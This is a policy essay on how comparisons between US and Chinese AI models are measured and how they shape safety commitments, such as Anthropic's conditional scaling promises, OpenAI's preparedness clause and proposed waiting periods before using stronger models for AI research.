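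Testing many versions raises the published score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions get ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average, which is about half the 40-point American lead in Stanford's yearbook. Votes cast after the release would gradually correct the error, but most headlines appear on the first day.

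Test conditions can also make the follower look further behind than it is for customers. The British and American testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring the models' capabilities, but it overstates how much more help a customer would get from the American models than from K3.

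Average scores can understate the capability of a cheap model in particular, because an attacker can afford to run it many times. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The follower may be months behind in reliability but much closer in what it can do with repeated attempts.

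The testers' choice of subject matters for the same reason. Governments test cyber skills because they are dangerous, and Chinese models happen to be weak in them. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found a longer lag in long simulated attacks than in tests of narrow skills. On the narrow tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closest to a Claude model released only 4.3 months earlier.

Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and outsiders who judge these companies by computing power alone would probably underestimate how close they are. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1, although DeepSeek had far less money and fewer advanced chips than OpenAI. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, which could be decisive in a war, but this is separate from how capable each copy is.

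## How comparisons enter safety decisions

Errors in a comparison matter most when someone bases a decision on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that mention rivals, so how they judge a competitor can affect how careful they have to be. In Washington, officials and executives use the estimated lead over China to argue about how much delay America can accept.

### Rules that need no comparison

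Many safety rules depend only on a company's own system. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, kept its largest planned run on hold, and suspended much of its research on Astra until the work could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI could make these decisions by testing its own model, whether or not Google had a stronger one.

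OpenAI took the same approach that autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would also apply regardless of what rival models had achieved.

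An evaluator can check rules of this kind with access to only one company. But a company that follows them may fall behind one that doesn't, which is why Anthropic changed its policy.

### Anthropic's promises about its rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic still promises some things regardless of what rivals do, such as keeping up its safeguards against biological weapons and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set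 the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
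| Competitors are careful | "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

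A model counts as *highly capable* if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to increase further. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the increase to AI, which suggests that the company is close to the second threshold.

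The first promise requires Anthropic to forecast what every rival will soon have, including unreleased models. The second requires it to judge every serious rival's safeguards. Anthropic makes both judgements itself and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and careless. The second promise does not apply if even one rival fails to show that it has contained the risk. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of showing this, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this does not commit it to pausing.

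Keeping the first promise also shrinks the lead that the promise depends on. Suppose Anthropic is seven months ahead, needs four months for safety work, and regards any lead above two months as significant. If its rivals keep going while it waits, it can finish the work and still be three months ahead. If it starts only three months ahead, the promise lapses after one month, before the work is finished. The size of the lead therefore determines how much safety work the promise guarantees, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

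Critics object to the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one, which a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called "massive". According to Zvi Mowshowitz, AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin made a similar complaint in October, and Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

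One advantage of a conditional promise over an unconditional one is that it rewards rivals for being careful. A competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down can help bring that about by showing that its own safeguards are good. This works only if Anthropic can recognise good safeguards and no other competitor gives it a reason not to slow down.

### When a rival is less careful

In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

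Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Its conditions are stricter than the line critics cite most often suggests. They rule out one kind of downward spiral, because if two companies had the same clause, only the more careful one could use it, and it would have to remain the more careful one. But companies could still lower their standards almost to the level of the least careful company in the industry.

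The clause requires a comparison of how dangerous the rival's system is and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders can test both once the system is on the market, so this comparison is easier than Anthropic's forecast of unreleased models. OpenAI still makes the comparison itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, though OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

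Anthropic allows for a similar argument, which it calls *marginal risk analysis*. A company using it argues that its model adds little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous. Suppose a rival's model creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and a second company wants to release a model just like it. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, and any criminal who wants to can already use the rival's, the second release adds nothing. If the danger is that each model may independently escape human control, the second release raises the chance of a disaster to 9.75 percent. The two models are equally capable in both cases, so a capability comparison can't show which case applies.

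If Anthropic relies on this argument, it has to publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve risk reports by themselves. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, although everyone who approves the report is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

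### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries. He argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them, which limits how much democracies can slow down together. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that democracies should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

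How much American companies could slow down without losing their lead over Chinese companies depends heavily on the estimate of that lead. A low estimate published in 2026 is about 1.5 months, for Kimi K3, and a high one from the same year is about 8 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows how long American companies could go slower before Chinese companies caught up, if the Chinese companies kept moving at the Americans' old speed.

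| American companies' new speed | Lead of 1.5 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1.5 months | 8 months |
| Half the old speed | 3 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters of the old speed | 6 months | 32 months |

If American companies halved their speed on 1 January 2027, they would lose their lead at the beginning of April 2027 on the low estimate and in May 2028 on the high one. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That range is also wide, since a 12-month lead would allow twice as much slowing as a 6-month lead.

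Even the high estimates of the lead fall short of the delay Amodei hopes for. He wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. A lead of 8 months is too short for a year's delay, and a lead of 12 months is barely enough. By his reasoning, then, democracies probably can't get the time he wants just by slowing their own development. They would also need to slow China down, through export controls or an agreement.

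The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace if American companies slowed down. A follower that relies on copying would have less to copy. In the earlier example of a follower that only copies, the lag settled at four months whatever the leader's speed. Real Chinese developers also make discoveries, so they would narrow the gap somewhat, but perhaps more slowly than the table suggests.

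Amodei's limit also depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination. If America had a three-month lead and delayed by five months, Chinese companies would be about two months ahead. Amodei's limit would be right if two months were enough for a decisive military advantage. Otherwise, America could slow down by more than its lead and catch up later.

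### The delays of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a federal law and announced measures that Anthropic would take alone. The law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its next ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without human involvement.

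Anthropic is trying a shorter version of this rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and had begun to restrict its most sensitive models to computing clusters that few people can use. Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January.

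Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland gives two estimates for each waiting period, one for AI that fully automates AI research and a longer one for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table lists the estimates beside the two leads.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Within a lead of 1.5 months? | Within a lead of 8 months? |
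|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues | about 2 to 4 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 to 5 months | No | Yes |

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in AI models. Even so, the table shows that America's lead is large enough for Anthropic's own measures on either estimate, so people can support them without first settling its size. The size does matter for the proposed law, because someone who accepts Amodei's limit should oppose the law if the lead is 1.5 months and could support it if the lead is 8 months.

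A six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days, probably mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run will start with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the delay substantial because he was comparing it with the gaps between leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months. Six weeks is nearly half of the longest recent lead on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could lose its place among American companies by releasing a model that late, even though the delay would barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

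Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem worried about that cost. However, Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

Tech Trenches also contrasts the delay with Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, which it had called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The November delay doesn't depend on rivals, but it ends whenever Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. Anthropic also decides whether research counts as capabilities work, which the 14-day wait forbids, or safety work, which it allows. A project to make a model better at finding flaws in software could reasonably count as either.

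### How large a lead is enough

Qian objects that people who want a larger lead before slowing down don't say how large it must be. Several people in Washington told her that stricter export controls would put America further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. She inferred from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

Qian thinks fear has more influence than measurement, because people who already fear losing to China look for evidence that confirms the fear. She argues that China's supposed advantages in talent and electricity would not matter much during a slowdown. For instance, leading Chinese companies pay researchers roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and a modest slowdown in America would not close that gap. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development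 unless people deal with the fear directly.

Trying to build a comfortable lead before slowing down may also bring forward the dangers that officials wanted time to prepare for. One way to widen the lead is to speed up American AI development, including by using AI to improve itself, which is what a slowdown is meant to control.

The best answer to Qian is that Amodei's argument implies a sufficient lead, even if nobody in Washington has named it. That lead is the length of the planned delay plus a margin for error. The proposed waiting period might delay dangerous capabilities by as much as five months. If estimates of the lead could be wrong by two months in either direction, a measured lead of seven months would be enough. If the delay were only two months, a measured lead of four months would be enough.

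Fear can be part of this calculation because it is sometimes rational. The published figures differ by a factor of five and leave out unreleased models. Someone who thinks that falling behind China would be much worse than rushing should want a margin of more than two months, but they can still say how many months. If someone would not accept a margin of any size, their position no longer depends on the size of the lead, so no measurement of it will change their mind.

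A few people have already used a lead as a reason for caution. As thezvi reads the November essay, Amodei believes America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks the lead leaves room for more of them than Amodei does. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei also said that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During the delay, Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners for cyber defence work. By Amodei's own account, given months later, Anthropic gave up part of its lead to be careful instead of trying to extend it.

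Lifland doubts that any realistic lead is enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing, which also depends on comparing the two countries.

### When a comparison informs a decision

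People often quote a comparison to defend a choice they would have made anyway. Three questions can help tell whether it informed the choice. The first is whether someone fixed the decision rule before seeing the figure, since officials without a fixed rule can ask for a larger lead each time they get one. The second is whether a higher or lower figure could have changed the choice in either direction, since a measurement is irrelevant if every possible figure supports the same choice. The third is whether a person with no stake in the answer checked the figure, since a company that checks its own figures can pick whichever comparison lets it continue.

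Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead is fairly well designed. Anthropic wrote the rule in advance, though it did not define "soon" or "a significant lead". The comparison can change the decision in either direction, since the company must delay if its lead is clear but not if it is narrow. But the promise also doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure of its lead. If it thought there was a 60 percent chance that no rival was close, it would hardly have "clear evidence", so it wouldn't have to delay.

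Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. This check is the weakest part of the process because the reviewers may have no way to see what OpenAI or Google is about to build. Evaluators with access to several companies could fill this gap by confirming only whether any rival was within, say, three months of Anthropic. If Anthropic also published the number of months it considers significant, outsiders could tell whether it had kept its promise.

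The argument about America's lead, as Qian heard it in Washington, has the opposite problem, because independent measurements exist but nobody has set a rule for using them. Epoch AI, which has no frontier model to sell, publishes scores for both countries' models. But people making the argument treat a small lead as a reason not to slow down and a large one as a reason to extend it, so no figure leads to a slowdown.

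Congress could fix this when it writes the waiting period into law. It might require at least 60 days whatever the US lead over China, and 90 days whenever an independent estimate put that lead above seven months. A new estimate could then lengthen or shorten the wait. Companies that wanted the shorter wait would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, so the law would also need to name the estimator and the method in advance. The 60-day minimum would still apply if the estimate turned out to be wrong.
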